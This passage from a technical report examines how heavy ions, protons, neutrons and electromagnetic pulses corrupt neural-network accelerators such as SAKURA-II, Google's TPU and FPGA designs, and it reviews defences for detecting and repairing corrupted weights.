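The team published no cross-section for data errors. It measured the average fluence before a persistent error for each network, but with so few runs the uncertainty was too large to distinguish between the networks. The errors resembled those from the proton test, and most were small changes in score that disappeared on the next inference. In one persistent case, ResNet-50's leading scores converged, so the network could hardly tell its categories apart. In the worst YOLOv5m failures, the network missed every real object and reported false ones in the corners of the picture.

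### Whether the weights were wrong

The team attributes the temporary errors to flipped weights. At the start of each inference, the card copies model data from its DRAM into the chip's 20 MB of memory, replacing any weight that an ion has flipped there. The explanation is plausible because ResNet-50's roughly 26 million weights would not all fit on the chip even as INT8. However, a wrong intermediate result or a disturbed multiplication would also be gone by the next inference.

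In the proton test, the temporary upsets within a run shifted a score by exactly the same amount each time. This is evidence against random weight errors, because flips in different weights should shift the score by different amounts. One part of the circuit or one step in the program probably failed repeatedly. Roffe and colleagues had no explanation and called for more research.

Corrupted weights are an even less likely cause of the persistent errors. These errors survived a reload of the model from the host, which should have replaced any corrupted weight, and they continued into the next run. The false boxes also changed from one inference to the next, whereas a weight stuck at a wrong value would produce the same boxes each time for the same image. A corrupted setting or control circuit that only a restart resets would better explain the errors. (On the Neural Compute Stick 2, by contrast,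 reloading the model repaired every collapse after an electromagnetic pulse.) The proton report nevertheless suggests that both temporary and persistent upsets can result from damage to the model's parameters in memory.

Both SAKURA reports mention writing a known pattern into the card's memory and checking it after irradiation, which would have given a useful direct count of flipped bits, but the published results cover only network outputs and hangs. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, see this as a general problem with commercial accelerators, whose closed designs keep engineers from developing protections they can verify. The arithmetic can also fail while the weights are intact. *Thinking Inside the Box* describes beam tests, some with heavy ions, in which faults in Google's AI chips corrupted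 rectangular blocks of a calculation's output.

The SAKURA tests may also understate how long weight errors would last in orbit. Particles there would hit the DRAM as well as the accelerator chip, and an unrepaired weight error in DRAM could last beyond one inference, until the host reloaded the model.

### From a cross-section to a time between hangs

As in a neutron test, the rate R at which SAKURA-II would hang in space is its cross-section σ times the natural flux φ. The average time T between hangs is the inverse:

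$$R = \sigma\,\phi, \qquad T = \frac{1}{R}$$

In open space, about a million heavy cosmic-ray ions pass through each square centimetre per year. At that rate, the limiting cross-section of 10⁻⁴ cm² gives 100 hangs a year, or one every 3.7 days.

That is far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every ion is as harmful as the most heavily ionising ones. At high speed, an ion's LET is proportional to the square of its charge. A fast proton has a LET of about 0.0017 in silicon, so a fast carbon nucleus, with a charge of 6, has 36 times as much, or 0.06. Iron, with a charge of 26, reaches about 1.1. The SAKURA-II curve starts at 0.9, so fast carbon nuclei cause no hangs and fast iron nuclei cause few.

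A proper estimate adds up the contributions at every LET, where f(L) is the flux of ions per unit of LET:

$$R = \int \sigma(L)\, f(L)\, dL$$

NASA's report includes such estimates, made with an ESA program that models the particles in space. The last column follows from the other two:

| Environment | Mission | Expected functional interrupts | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey to the Moon | 1 year | 0.25 | 4.0 years |
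| Geosynchronous orbit | 5 years | 0.75 | 6.6 years |
| Low Earth orbit, 800 km | 7 years | 0.81 to 0.94 | 7.4 to 8.6 years |

For the journey to the Moon, the full calculation gives a rate 400 times lower than the simple one. In low Earth orbit, protons cause almost all the expected interrupts, and the team apparently calculated the protons' effect from the heavy-ion curve.

Solar storms raise the interrupt rate sharply, to 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ per second, or 0.029 per day, on the worst day in geosynchronous orbit. If interrupts occur at random at a rate R, the chance of getting through a time t without one is e^(−Rt), or 97.2% for that day. The estimated rate for the worst day on a lunar journey is nearly the same, so the chance of getting through that day without an interrupt should also be about 97%. The report gives 99.5%, which is the value for four hours.

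These times apply only to hangs. Without a cross-section for data errors, the same calculation cannot predict how often the card would return a wrong answer, let alone how often an ion would corrupt a weight.

### The company's claims

EdgeCortix has used both sets of tests in its publicity. Cox (2025), in *EdgeCortix Inc.'s SAKURA-I AI Accelerator Demonstrates Radiation Resilience, Advancing AI-Driven Space Exploration*, repeats the company's claims that SAKURA-I "suffered no negative events" and had far fewer temporary effects than comparable products. The first claim is true only if "negative" means destructive, because a quarter of the proton runs ended in a functional interrupt.

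Neither NASA's proton report nor its SAKURA-II report compares the cards with competing products. An older NASA estimate gives the second claim some support. Casey and colleagues estimated one interrupt every 12 days for the Neural Compute Stick 2, about 200 times SAKURA-II's rate in geosynchronous orbit, but their figure includes persistent wrong answers and may assume a different amount of shielding.

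The announcement *NASA Validates Radiation-Resilient SAKURA-II AI Accelerator for Orbital and Lunar Missions*, published by I-Connect007, presents the test as proof that the card suits low Earth orbit, geosynchronous orbit and the Moon. Roffe and his colleagues are more cautious. They write that a spacecraft may need redundant hardware or planned resets, and should check that the card still works, weekly in low Earth orbit, every few days on a lunar mission and daily in geosynchronous orbit.

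The tests also left out some conditions that matter for a mission. NASA kept the card at room temperature and cooled it with compressed air, but latch-up is generally more likely in a hot chip. The reports do not cover the radiation dose that builds up over years. They are also not fully independent of EdgeCortix, which employs five of the proton report's seven authors and three of the SAKURA-II report's six.

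### Myriad 2 in CERN's lead beam

In November 2018 ESA tested the Myriad 2, the predecessor of the Neural Compute Stick 2's processor, at the Super Proton Synchrotron at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. According to RADSAGA, a project on radiation and electronics, the beam consisted of lead nuclei at 160 GeV per nucleon. That is 16,000 times the energy per nucleon of a typical test beam.

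Such ions pass through a closed package with energy left over. Garcia Alia and colleagues explain that this lets researchers test chips with stacked structures, which may be too difficult or costly to open without breaking them. Tests with these ions also show whether LET alone is a sufficient measure of an ion's effect. Two ions with the same LET but different speeds leave tracks of different widths and cause different nuclear reactions.

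The beam's high energy keeps its LET low. By the rule for fast ions, lead, with a charge of 82, has a LET of only about 11, roughly a quarter of the highest value in the SAKURA-II test. A tester using only this beam could not measure how the cross-section rises from its threshold to its limit.

ESA tested the Myriad 2 chip with the Irish company Ubotica. Soon afterwards, both ESA and Garcia Alia and colleagues wrote that the results were still being analysed. Furano and colleagues later reported radiation tests of all the chip's memories. According to the pose-estimation study's summary of their work, the chip still functioned fully after a total dose of 49 kilorads, but a total dose does not show how often a single ion flips a bit. None of these accounts gives a heavy-ion cross-section or describes how the beam affected a network's outputs, so they offer no evidence about corrupted weights.

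CERN has since opened its lead beam to companies for a few weeks a year (Accelerating News, *HEARTS’ CERN facility completes second successful radiation testing campaign*).

### Heavy ions on 3D NAND flash

ESA also tested 3D NAND flash at CERN. This is the memory inside solid-state drives, where a device may keep its model file before loading the weights into DRAM. Its cells are stacked in vertical columns. Each cell stores data as trapped charge, which sets the threshold voltage at which its transistor conducts. An ion can release some of that charge and shift the threshold voltage. If the shift is large enough, the chip reads a different value, and the error remains until the cell is rewritten.

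Unlike the accelerator tests, experiments on flash can measure the stored data directly. Yang Jiao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences fired heavy ions at 128-layer flash built as two stacked decks. They measured the cells' threshold voltages to analyse how the number and size of multi-cell upsets, in which one ion changes several cells, depend on LET. Their abstract appears in StorageNewsletter's *Heavy Ion Induced SEUs and Layer Dependence in Dual-Deck 3D NAND Flash* (2025).

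The number of upsets also varied between memory layers, in a pattern that Jiao and colleagues link to the two decks and the etching of the holes. A likely reason is that the holes narrow toward the bottom of each deck, so cell size varies with depth. If so, the chance that an ion corrupts a given weight depends partly on which memory layer stores it.

The ion's direction probably matters too. The chip reads flash in pages, each with its own error-correcting code, and the cells of one column belong to different pages. An ion that travels down a column might leave one wrong bit in each of many pages, which the codes can easily repair, while one that crosses a layer sideways could put several wrong bits into the same page.

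Jiao and colleagues examined the memory cells, not a network stored in them, so their study does not show how much accuracy a model would lose. A drive's error correction would normally repair a few wrong bits before the weights reached DRAM. But errors from ions accumulate in data that isn't rewritten, and a page may eventually contain more than the drive can correct.

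## Protons and neutrons on a TPU and on FPGA accelerators

Heavy ions do the most damage per particle, but most particles that reach a chip are much lighter. Satellites in low orbits are exposed mainly to protons, which come from the Sun and from belts where Earth's magnetic field traps them. On the ground, most upsets are caused by neutrons, which cosmic rays produce by striking atoms high in the atmosphere.

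This report groups protons and neutrons with heavy ions because they upset a chip mostly through the fragments of the silicon nuclei they strike. A 67 MeV proton has a LET of only about 0.008, but the fragments can have a LET above 10. Because these collisions are rare, a test needs far more protons or neutrons than heavy ions.

A neutron beam passes through a closed package, so the chip needs no thinning, but the beam also reaches the equipment around the chip. *Radiation Experiments on AI accelerators* (Rech, 2024) reports that two drives or memory cards and two Raspberry Pi computers failed in neutron tests despite boron shielding, and that three of the host computers' memory modules failed permanently. Four graphics cards also had memory problems. In the heavy-ion tests used for comparison, one accelerator hung and a reboot fixed it.

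### Google's TPU in a proton beam

Google is studying whether it could run AI data centres on solar-powered satellites. The plan depends on Google's accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), working in orbit without special protection against radiation. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, tested a Trillium TPU and the server that controls it with 67 MeV protons from a cyclotron in California.

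The main heat sink covered the top of the chip, so the beam came from below, through a sheet of aluminium, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board. The protons that reached the silicon therefore had energies below 67 MeV, and these energies varied. The beam was wide enough to cover both the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM in the same package. The team ran memory tests, arithmetic tests that hardly used the HBM, and a complete transformer, the type of network behind language models.

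The results give the average dose D, in rads, that the chip absorbed per error. One rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so the cross-section is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{7.9\times10^{6}\,D} \approx \frac{1.27\times10^{-7}}{D}\ \text{cm}^2$$

For silent data corruption, this gives 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip. Agüera y Arcas's team estimates that a chip in the planned low orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, would absorb about 150 rads per year. Dividing 150 by D gives the expected number of events per year:

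| Event | Average dose per event | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload | 7.5 to 10.4 |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |
| Server crash, from its processor | 450 rad | 0.33 |
| Server crash, from its memory | 400 rad | 0.38 |

A TPU would crash about once every 33 years but give a silently wrong result roughly every five or six weeks. The server that controls it would crash about once every 17 months.

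At one inference per second, about one result in three million would be wrong. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this error rate is probably acceptable for a model in use, but they leave open how it would affect training. Training uses each result to adjust the weights, so one wrong result can leave a lasting error in the model. Training also uses many chips at once, and a thousand TPUs would together produce about one silent corruption per hour and one uncorrectable memory error every two and a half hours.

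The yearly figures could easily be off by a factor of two, because they assume that a rad in orbit does the same harm as a rad in the beam. A 200 MeV proton deposits roughly half as much dose as a 67 MeV one, so it takes about twice as many of the faster protons to deliver one rad, and each of them could hit a nucleus. The beam also contained no heavy ions, but this probably matters less, since NASA estimated that protons would cause almost all of SAKURA-II's interrupts in low orbit.

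The number of silent errors caused by wrong weights is unknown. Some results were wrong even though the HBM's error correction had reported no uncorrectable error. The team concludes that most silent errors arose in the processor's logic and on-chip SRAM. A flipped weight in that SRAM could cause such an error, but so could a wrong intermediate result or a faulty multiplication. The team also couldn't count the single-bit flips in the HBM, because the memory's firmware reports corrected errors only above a threshold fixed by the vendor. The team doesn't report how many of the corruptions would have changed the model's answer.

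Accumulated dose was less of a problem. The HBM began to show irregularities after 2,000 rads, nearly three times the 750 rads expected over a five-year mission. The other tests kept running up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team tried on a single chip.

### Thirty-nine wrong answers in a row

Memon and colleagues criticise closed accelerators for being hard to protect. They tested an open-source one, Tensil, on a Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores. The cores ran Linux, and the FPGA ran ResNet-20, a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. The weights were in a separate DRAM chip without error correction.

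The team used ten photographs of trucks, dogs, horses, ships, an airplane and a frog, all of which the network had classified correctly before the test. The program chose among them at random, in blocks of 100 that each took about 2.3 seconds. After each block, it reloaded the FPGA's configuration and the model. The protons had energies of 20, 40 or 58 MeV.

In one block at 58 MeV, the first 61 answers were right and the remaining 39 were all "bird", a category none of the ten photographs belonged to. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The program was still running, Linux had logged no related error, the memory test before the block had passed, and the power readings before and after it were normal. A watchdog relying on any of these signs would have missed the failure.

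A frozen output would have repeated the last correct answer, "dog", and all-zero scores would have produced "airplane", the first category in the list, so neither explains the sequence. Memon's team suggests that the cause could have been a wrong constant in the stored model, a stuck adder or a fault that made the program skip layers.

A single wrong bit in the last layer's bias for "bird" would probably be enough to make "bird" the winning category. Tensil stored its numbers in 16 bits, eight of them after the binary point, so changing the second-highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 64 to the "bird" score, which is probably more than any other category would receive. The experiment saved only the winning category, not the scores, so nobody can check this.

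Reloading the configuration and the model should have repaired all three kinds of fault, but the next block failed to start. If the same fault caused both failures, it was somewhere the reload did not reach, so it was not a wrong weight or bias. If a second particle stopped the next block, a wrong weight or bias could still have caused the first failure.

The only other silent failure was a block at 40 MeV with three wrong answers, and the block after it also failed to start. Interruptions were more common. Of the seven the team counted, two needed a program restart, four needed a reboot or reset, and one ended only after the team stopped the beam and cut the power.

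The test probably missed some silent failures. The team has records of the answers for only 20 of the 49 blocks it started at 40 and 58 MeV, the energies at which both known cases occurred. The test also could not detect errors that changed the scores but left the answer correct.

All nine failures happened while a wide beam covered the DRAM and other parts of the board, and none happened with a narrower beam aimed at the Zynq chip. The DRAM may have been responsible, but accumulated radiation could also explain the difference, because the team ran all the wide-beam tests last. Only three of the failures allow a comparison at equal energy. The calculated probability that all three would occur under the wide beam by chance ranges from 1.6% to 46%, depending on how the team interprets its incomplete records.

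### When the circuit itself changes

Much of an FPGA's configuration memory consists of lookup tables, which implement logic gates. A six-input table stores 64 bits, one output for each combination of inputs. If a particle flips one of these bits, the circuit gives the wrong output whenever the corresponding combination occurs. Other configuration bits connect wires, and a flip there can cut off a signal or send it to the wrong place. The fault lasts until someone reloads the configuration, and it can corrupt every multiplication that uses the damaged part.

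Many flips have no effect because a design never uses the whole chip. For the Tensil design, the manufacturer's software marked 13.2 million of 30.9 million configuration bits as essential.

Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, exposed a small MNIST digit classifier on SRAM-based FPGAs to neutrons at Los Alamos. In about 64 hours, the chips received as many neutrons as they would in three million years at sea level. Whenever an output was wrong, the researchers ran the same image again. The second output was always wrong too, so they recorded no transient faults. Damage to the configuration memory could have caused these persistent errors, but so could a flipped weight stored on the chip.

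A comparison with flash-based FPGAs supports the same explanation. Neutrons hardly affect the configuration memory of these FPGAs, so any failures must start elsewhere. In *Reliability Exploration of System-on-Chip with Multi-bit-width Accelerator*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran the same accelerator on three flash-based boards and one SRAM-based board in a neutron beam in Japan. For most of the test, they reset the boards after each round without reloading the configuration.

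In those runs, the accelerator on the SRAM-based board hung or misclassified an image 28 times. The three flash-based boards together received more than three times as many neutrons but had nine such failures. Per neutron, the accelerator on the SRAM-based board failed about ten times as often, even though that board had a tool for finding and repairing configuration errors. The two kinds of board differ in other ways, so the configuration memory may not account for all of the difference.

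### Fewer errors, but more of them harmful

Libano's team built its digit classifier in FP32, FP16 and INT8. All three versions were 95% accurate without radiation, and the team tested them on 100 images that they classified correctly. It called an error critical if it changed the network's answer and tolerable if it changed only the scores. The rate of misclassification is the rate of errors multiplied by the critical share:

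$$\sigma_{\text{misclassified}} = \sigma_{\text{error}} \times \text{critical share}$$

The last column of the table follows from the other two:

| Format | Errors, for every 100 in FP32 | Critical share | Misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| FP16 | 78 | 18% | 14 |
| INT8 | 28 | 15% | 4 |

FP16 had fewer errors than FP32 but about twice as many misclassifications. INT8 had the fewest of both, although its errors were twice as likely as FP32's to be critical.

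The INT8 design had fewer errors because its circuits were smaller. An 8-bit integer multiplier takes up much less of the FPGA than a 32-bit floating-point multiplier, and the INT8 design used 64% fewer resources overall. The network therefore depends on fewer configuration bits, so fewer neutrons cause an error.

The critical share rose because a shorter format removes bits where a fault would have done little harm, so a larger proportion of the remaining faults are serious. In FP32, 23 of the 32 bits hold the fraction, and a fault in the circuitry for the lowest of these changes the result only slightly. When Libano and colleagues ignored deviations of up to 1%, 43% of the tolerable FP32 errors disappeared, compared with 8% for FP16 and none for INT8.

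The same arithmetic applies to stored weights. In the earlier example of four million weights under an ion beam, FP32 and INT8 had the same number of worst-case flips, but these made up 3% of all flips in FP32 and 12.5% in INT8.

In a second experiment, Libano's team separated the effect of circuit size from that of number format by building two INT8 versions of the classifier on a newer FPGA. One performed each layer's calculations one at a time, and the other performed them all at once, using 130 times as many resources. The larger version had errors 133 times as often, but the share of errors that were critical was almost the same, at 17% compared with 16%.

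The team nevertheless recommends the large circuit, which was more than 1,000 times faster and completed over seven times as many images between errors. The advantage in images between errors depends on the circuit running continuously. A camera that classifies 30 images per second would leave the large circuit idle most of the time, and neutrons can damage its configuration while it is idle too. The small circuit would be the better choice for the camera.

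Similarly, speed accounts for part of the gain when the team claims that INT8 completed over six times as many correct runs as FP32. For a device with a fixed workload, the improvement is closer to the 3.6 times implied by the lower error rate.

Binary weights are the extreme case, because each has only one bit and a flip turns +1 into −1. An earlier study by Libano's group, cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that binary weights in the convolutional layers made errors less likely, but the errors that did occur were more often critical. Binary networks also tend to be less accurate even without radiation.

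The critical share depends on the network as well as the format. Memon and colleagues summarise a neutron test by Agiakatsikas and colleagues, who ran the larger ResNet-50 on AMD's DPU, an accelerator that also calculates with 8-bit integers. Of 5,985 runs, 2,886 had wrong scores but the right answer and 46 had a wrong answer, so 1.6% of the runs with errors were critical. That is about a tenth of the share Libano's team found for its small INT8 classifier. Rech found that roughly one in ten silent errors was critical on a graphics card running an object detector.

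Integer weights also held up best under the electromagnetic pulse, but for a different reason. The floating-point networks collapsed because the pulse turned some of their weights into NaN, whereas in Libano's test the size of the circuit mattered most.

### Mixed bit widths in Kyoto

Cheng's group at Kyoto University studied networks that use different bit widths in different layers, which saves memory where a layer can tolerate coarse weights. The group trained three versions of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. Before the beam test, it flipped every bit of every weight in turn by software and ran 100 images each time. This took three months and 102 million inferences. The last column adds up the results for all layers:

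| Version | Accuracy | Size of weights | Inferences that a flip made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 throughout | 98.5% | 61 kB | 1 in 121,000 |
| INT4 and INT8 | 95.4% | 31 kB | 1 in 2,200 |
| INT2, INT4 and INT8 | 90.3% | 36 kB | 1 in 1,400 |

A random flip was about 55 times as likely to cause a misclassification in the second network as in the first. The second network has half as many weight bits for a particle to hit, but this offsets little of the difference. About 77% of the misclassifications came from flips in the top two bits of a weight.

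The group's explanation is that each bit of a short weight carries more information. That must be part of the answer, but the networks also differed in other ways. The first and second networks both store the 150 weights of their first layer as INT8, but flips in that layer caused 7 misclassifications in the first network and 591 in the second. The format of those weights cannot explain the difference. The second network was less accurate even before any flips, so it may have had smaller margins on the inputs it classified correctly, and its coarser later layers may amplify an error.

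Cheng's group also accounted for how long each weight stays in the accelerator's buffer, since a particle has more time to hit a weight that stays longer. A weight in a convolutional layer remains there while the accelerator applies it across the image, but one in a fully connected layer is needed for only 90 nanoseconds. With this correction, the second network was about 20 times as vulnerable as the first, and the third about nine times. These factors are rough, because the calculated time for the first layer's weights, 1.17 milliseconds, is longer than the 0.84 milliseconds the group measured for a whole inference.

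In the neutron beam, the difference between the networks disappeared. On the flash-based boards, the accelerator hung or gave a wrong answer seven times with the first network, nine with the second and eight with the third, after exposure to similar numbers of neutrons. In the whole test, the group could trace only two misclassifications to a flipped weight or intermediate value.

Most of the serious failures were crashes of the small processor that controls the accelerator. Its program and data stayed in SRAM for long periods, so errors accumulated, whereas the accelerator kept fetching fresh weights from DRAM. The next weakest part was the accelerator's control registers, which hold settings such as the image size or the address of the weights. In the software test, about half of the bit flips in these registers caused a misclassification and about 40% stopped the accelerator. Flipping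 a bit in the address of the convolutional weights changed the answer 70% of the time, because the accelerator read the wrong part of memory.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that designers of devices that are not safety-critical could ignore flipped weights. This is reasonable for hardware like theirs, which regularly reloads its weights, but it would be risky for a chip that keeps weights in SRAM for months.

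### A spiking network that keeps its weights on the chip

In a spiking neural network, each neuron adds up the weighted pulses it receives and sends its own pulse when the total passes a threshold. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source spiking processor called ODIN on a flash-based FPGA in a British neutron beam. ODIN stores its weights in on-chip memory and can keep adjusting them while it runs, so the team could test whether learning repairs radiation damage.

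Unlike most accelerator tests, this one measured flipped weight bits directly. Learning was switched off, so any change in the weight memory had to come from the beam. The team counted 492 flips among 262,144 bits after 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, which gives a cross-section of 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm² for the whole memory. At sea level, that corresponds to about one flip every 2,100 years in this memory.

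This measurement casts doubt on the absolute failure rates from Kyoto, where the flash-based boards used FPGAs from the same family. The Kyoto processor had about a million bits of program and data memory. Even if every flip in that memory caused a crash, Nijsink's rate per bit would give a crash cross-section of only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ cm². Cheng's group reports a value more than 70 times as high. Either something else caused most of the crashes or the group underestimated the number of neutrons. The group's comparisons between boards would still hold if an error affected all the boards equally.

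ODIN recognised about 82% of MNIST digits, and its accuracy stayed stable in runs of about 20 minutes, with or without learning. This is weak evidence of robustness because the network used only 10,240 of the memory's bits, and on average one of these flipped per run.

Six longer runs, all with learning switched on, lasted more than four hours each. Accuracy suddenly collapsed in two of them. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that something other than flipped weights caused the collapses, because accuracy declined more gradually when they simulated weight flips.

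The evidence that learning helps comes from those simulations, in which the team flipped weight bits at the measured rate and let the network relearn at intervals. When the intervals equaled 20 hours of beam time, learning made little difference. At 120 hours, or about 365 flips among the bits in use, the learning network lost accuracy at first but later tended to stay more accurate than the one that could not learn.

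Nijsink and colleagues argue that learning could replace storing three copies of the weights, which takes extra memory. But their simulation leaves out whatever caused the two collapses in the beam, and both happened while the network was learning. Learning might have contributed by adjusting undamaged weights in response to a fault elsewhere. A long run without learning would have helped to settle this, but the team did not have enough beam time.

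## Detecting and repairing corrupted weights

Nijsink's team let a network relearn its weights after radiation damaged them. Most devices have fixed weights, so engineers have to detect and repair the damage without relearning. The reference images and watchdog timers proposed for the inference stick check a device from the outside, while the protections below work on the weights or the calculations that use them.

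Researchers had proposed many of these protections by 2023, but Dumont and colleagues wrote that year that, to their knowledge, no defence designed for weight attacks had been tried against physical faults. In *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, also from 2023, Maji, Lee and colleagues described a chip they had tested with electromagnetic pulses.

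### A chip that checks its weights with a cipher

The team demonstrated the chip on a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. The card reader extracts features from the print and sends them to the chip, which reads the network's weights from DRAM and decides whether the print matches. A pulse could corrupt the weights or features on their way to the chip, or the calculation inside it. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates attacks on external memory and its wiring from attacks on the accelerator. Maji's chip has a different protection against each kind of attack.

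Protection for the weights starts with a parity bit, which is set to make the total number of 1s even. It replaces the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight, so the model doesn't get larger. For example, the weight 35 is 00100011, which has three 1s, so its last bit becomes 0 and the weight becomes 34. No weight changes by more than one step, and the network lost almost no accuracy.

A parity check alone misses any even number of flips in the same weight. The pulse that Breier and colleagues fired at a memory chip often left the bytes FF, 00, 3C and FE. All but FE contain an even number of 1s and would pass the check.

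Encryption closes this gap. The team divides the model into blocks of 64 weights and arranges the bits of each block in eight rows, the first holding the top bit of every weight, the second the next bit, and so on. It then encrypts each row with Craft, a cipher that processes 64 bits at a time. The chip decrypts the rows as it reads them. If even one encrypted bit is wrong, its row decrypts to random-looking bits. This changes one bit in about half of the 64 weights, which makes their parity wrong.

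When a fault damages a single row, detection is certain. Decryption never turns two different encrypted rows into the same result, so at least one weight must end up with exactly one wrong bit. When it damages several rows, the errors could cancel out in every weight, but the probability is only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{64} \approx 5\times10^{-20}$$

Because the encryption also depends on the memory address, the chip should detect the address errors that Liu, Guo and Tang found in DRAM, where a read returned the contents of another location.

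The usual alternative, a 64-bit cryptographic checksum for every block, would take 12.5% more memory. One checksum for the whole model would take almost no extra memory, but the chip would have to fetch the entire model again after any error.

These checks cannot detect a disturbed multiplication, so the team also uses the cipher as a sensor. The cipher circuit runs alongside the network, and a small extra circuit checks the parity of each group of four bits in the cipher's internal state. A pulse that disturbs the network's arithmetic will probably disturb the cipher too, causing a parity mismatch. Because the sensor doesn't examine the network's results, a mismatch shows only that something has disturbed the chip, which can then repeat the calculation.

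This relies on the pulse affecting a wide area. A laser spot or an ion could disturb one multiplier without affecting the cipher. Maji and colleagues claim protection only against electromagnetic faults. The journal version, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, also considers clock glitches, which are brief disturbances of the chip's clock signal.

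The protections enlarge the chip by 5.9%. At the chip's lowest voltage and clock speed, they raise the energy for one multiplication and addition by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules. For comparison, the team cites an encryption chip that detects faults by duplicating its calculation, which takes 104% more area.

The researchers switched off the protections and searched for the position where a 4 mm coil did the most harm. They then switched the protections on and made 100,000 attempts each to corrupt the model, the input and the calculation. The chip detected every error, so the true miss rate for each kind of fault tested is probably below 3 in 100,000.

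The result for the calculation is the most informative, because only an experiment can show how reliably a pulse disturbs the cipher as well as the arithmetic. For the weights, nearly perfect detection already follows from the mathematics. The paper does not make clear whether pulses caused the errors in the model, which were mainly in its biases, or the team inserted them directly. It also does not report the sensor's false alarm rate.

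After a failed check, the chip can request the data again, which repairs an error that occurred in transit. If the DRAM holds the wrong bits, the data fails the check again, and the system needs a clean copy from elsewhere.

### Error-correcting codes

A single parity bit shows that something is wrong but not where. An error-correcting code (ECC) uses several check bits, each covering a different selection of the data. One flipped bit makes a particular combination of checks fail, and the combination identifies the bit. With r check bits there are 2ʳ combinations. The code needs one for each of the k data bits, one for each check bit and one for "no error":

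$$2^r \ge k + r + 1$$

A code needs at least seven check bits to repair one wrong bit in a word with 64 data bits. Memory makers commonly add an eighth, making the word 72 bits long, so that the code can also distinguish two wrong bits from one, although it can't repair both.

This suits rare, isolated flips. It would have repaired the faults from a single spot of Dumont's laser, which set one bit per word. Breier's pulse, however, left at least 6% of the bits wrong. In a 72-bit word, that is 72 × 0.06, or about 4.3 wrong bits on average. If the errors were scattered at random, the probability that a word had no more than one would be

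$$0.94^{72} + 72 \times 0.06 \times 0.94^{71} \approx 0.012 + 0.053 = 0.065$$

The code would therefore deliver only 6.5% of the words correctly. About 81% would contain three or more wrong bits, which the code can wrongly treat as a single error, flipping another bit and reporting a successful repair.

The real errors were clustered, since the pulse overwrote runs of bytes and left others intact. As an extreme case, suppose it had overwritten 15% of the words completely and spared the rest. The average would still be 4.3 wrong bits per word, but the damaged words would have about 29 each:

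| Wrong bits in a word | Errors scattered at random | Errors confined to 15% of words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% of words | 85% of words |
| One, which the code repairs | 5% | almost none |
| Two or more | 93% | 15% |

Clustering leaves many more weights intact. The code can repair hardly any of the damaged ones, but it would flag most of them. Its eight check bits have 256 possible combinations, of which one indicates no error and 72 each identify a single flipped bit. The other 183 indicate an error that the code cannot repair. If the damage is effectively random, the code has about a 71% chance of reporting such an error.

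Assigning neighbouring cells to different words helps an error-correcting code repair a cluster of flips from one ion. But it would make repair harder after a pulse that corrupts 6% of the chip, because it would spread the damage into nearly every word.

The code covers errors on the bus if the processor checks it after the transfer, but not if the memory chip checks it before sending the data.

### Checksums and hashes

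A device that only needs to detect errors can use much less extra memory. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, propose a checksum against the Bit-Flip Attack. They simulated 1,000 flips chosen by that attack in ResNet-18 and found that 913 hit a weight's top bit, so they designed the checksum mainly to protect that bit. The program divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and keeps two bits of the sum M:

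$$S_A = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{256} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

One flipped top bit changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out. To make this unlikely, the program builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory, and a secret key determines whether it adds or subtracts each one.

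The program recalculates the two bits as the weights arrive from DRAM. If they don't match the stored ones, it sets the whole group to zero, which usually does little harm because most weights are small. In simulation, ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing the flagged groups raised it to 61% with 512 weights per group and to 66% with 128. With groups of 512, the stored bits take up 5.6 kB and the checks add 1.8% to the inference time. A standard error-detecting code needed 36.4 kB and added about five times as much time.

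An attacker who knows about the checksum could flip the second-highest bits instead. Li and colleagues found that this attack takes about 30 flips rather than ten on a smaller network, and that storing a third bit of the sum detects these flips.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash, a short value calculated from all the weights in a layer. Their program keeps an 8-bit value h and updates it with each weight x, using a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order:

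$$h_n = T\left(h_{n-1} \oplus x_n\right)$$

The operation ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T gives a different output for every input, so changing one weight always changes the final value. If several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the final value stays the same.

The program hashes only the layers that an earlier analysis found most vulnerable. It detected every simulated attack while using less than 1.3 kB of storage and adding less than 1% to the running time on an embedded graphics processor. After an alarm, the user reloads the original weights.

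These methods are designed for a few well-chosen flips. Javaheripi and Koushanfar exclude random flips because such flips seldom reduce accuracy. Their method doesn't hash every layer, so a stray particle could easily hit a layer without a hash. RADAR covers every layer, but its repair would fail after a pulse like Breier's. With 15% of the bytes wrong, a group of 512 weights would contain about 77 wrong ones. Roughly a quarter of the groups would still match their two stored bits by chance, so RADAR would leave their errors in place. It would set the other groups to zero, which would delete most of the weights in that part of the memory.

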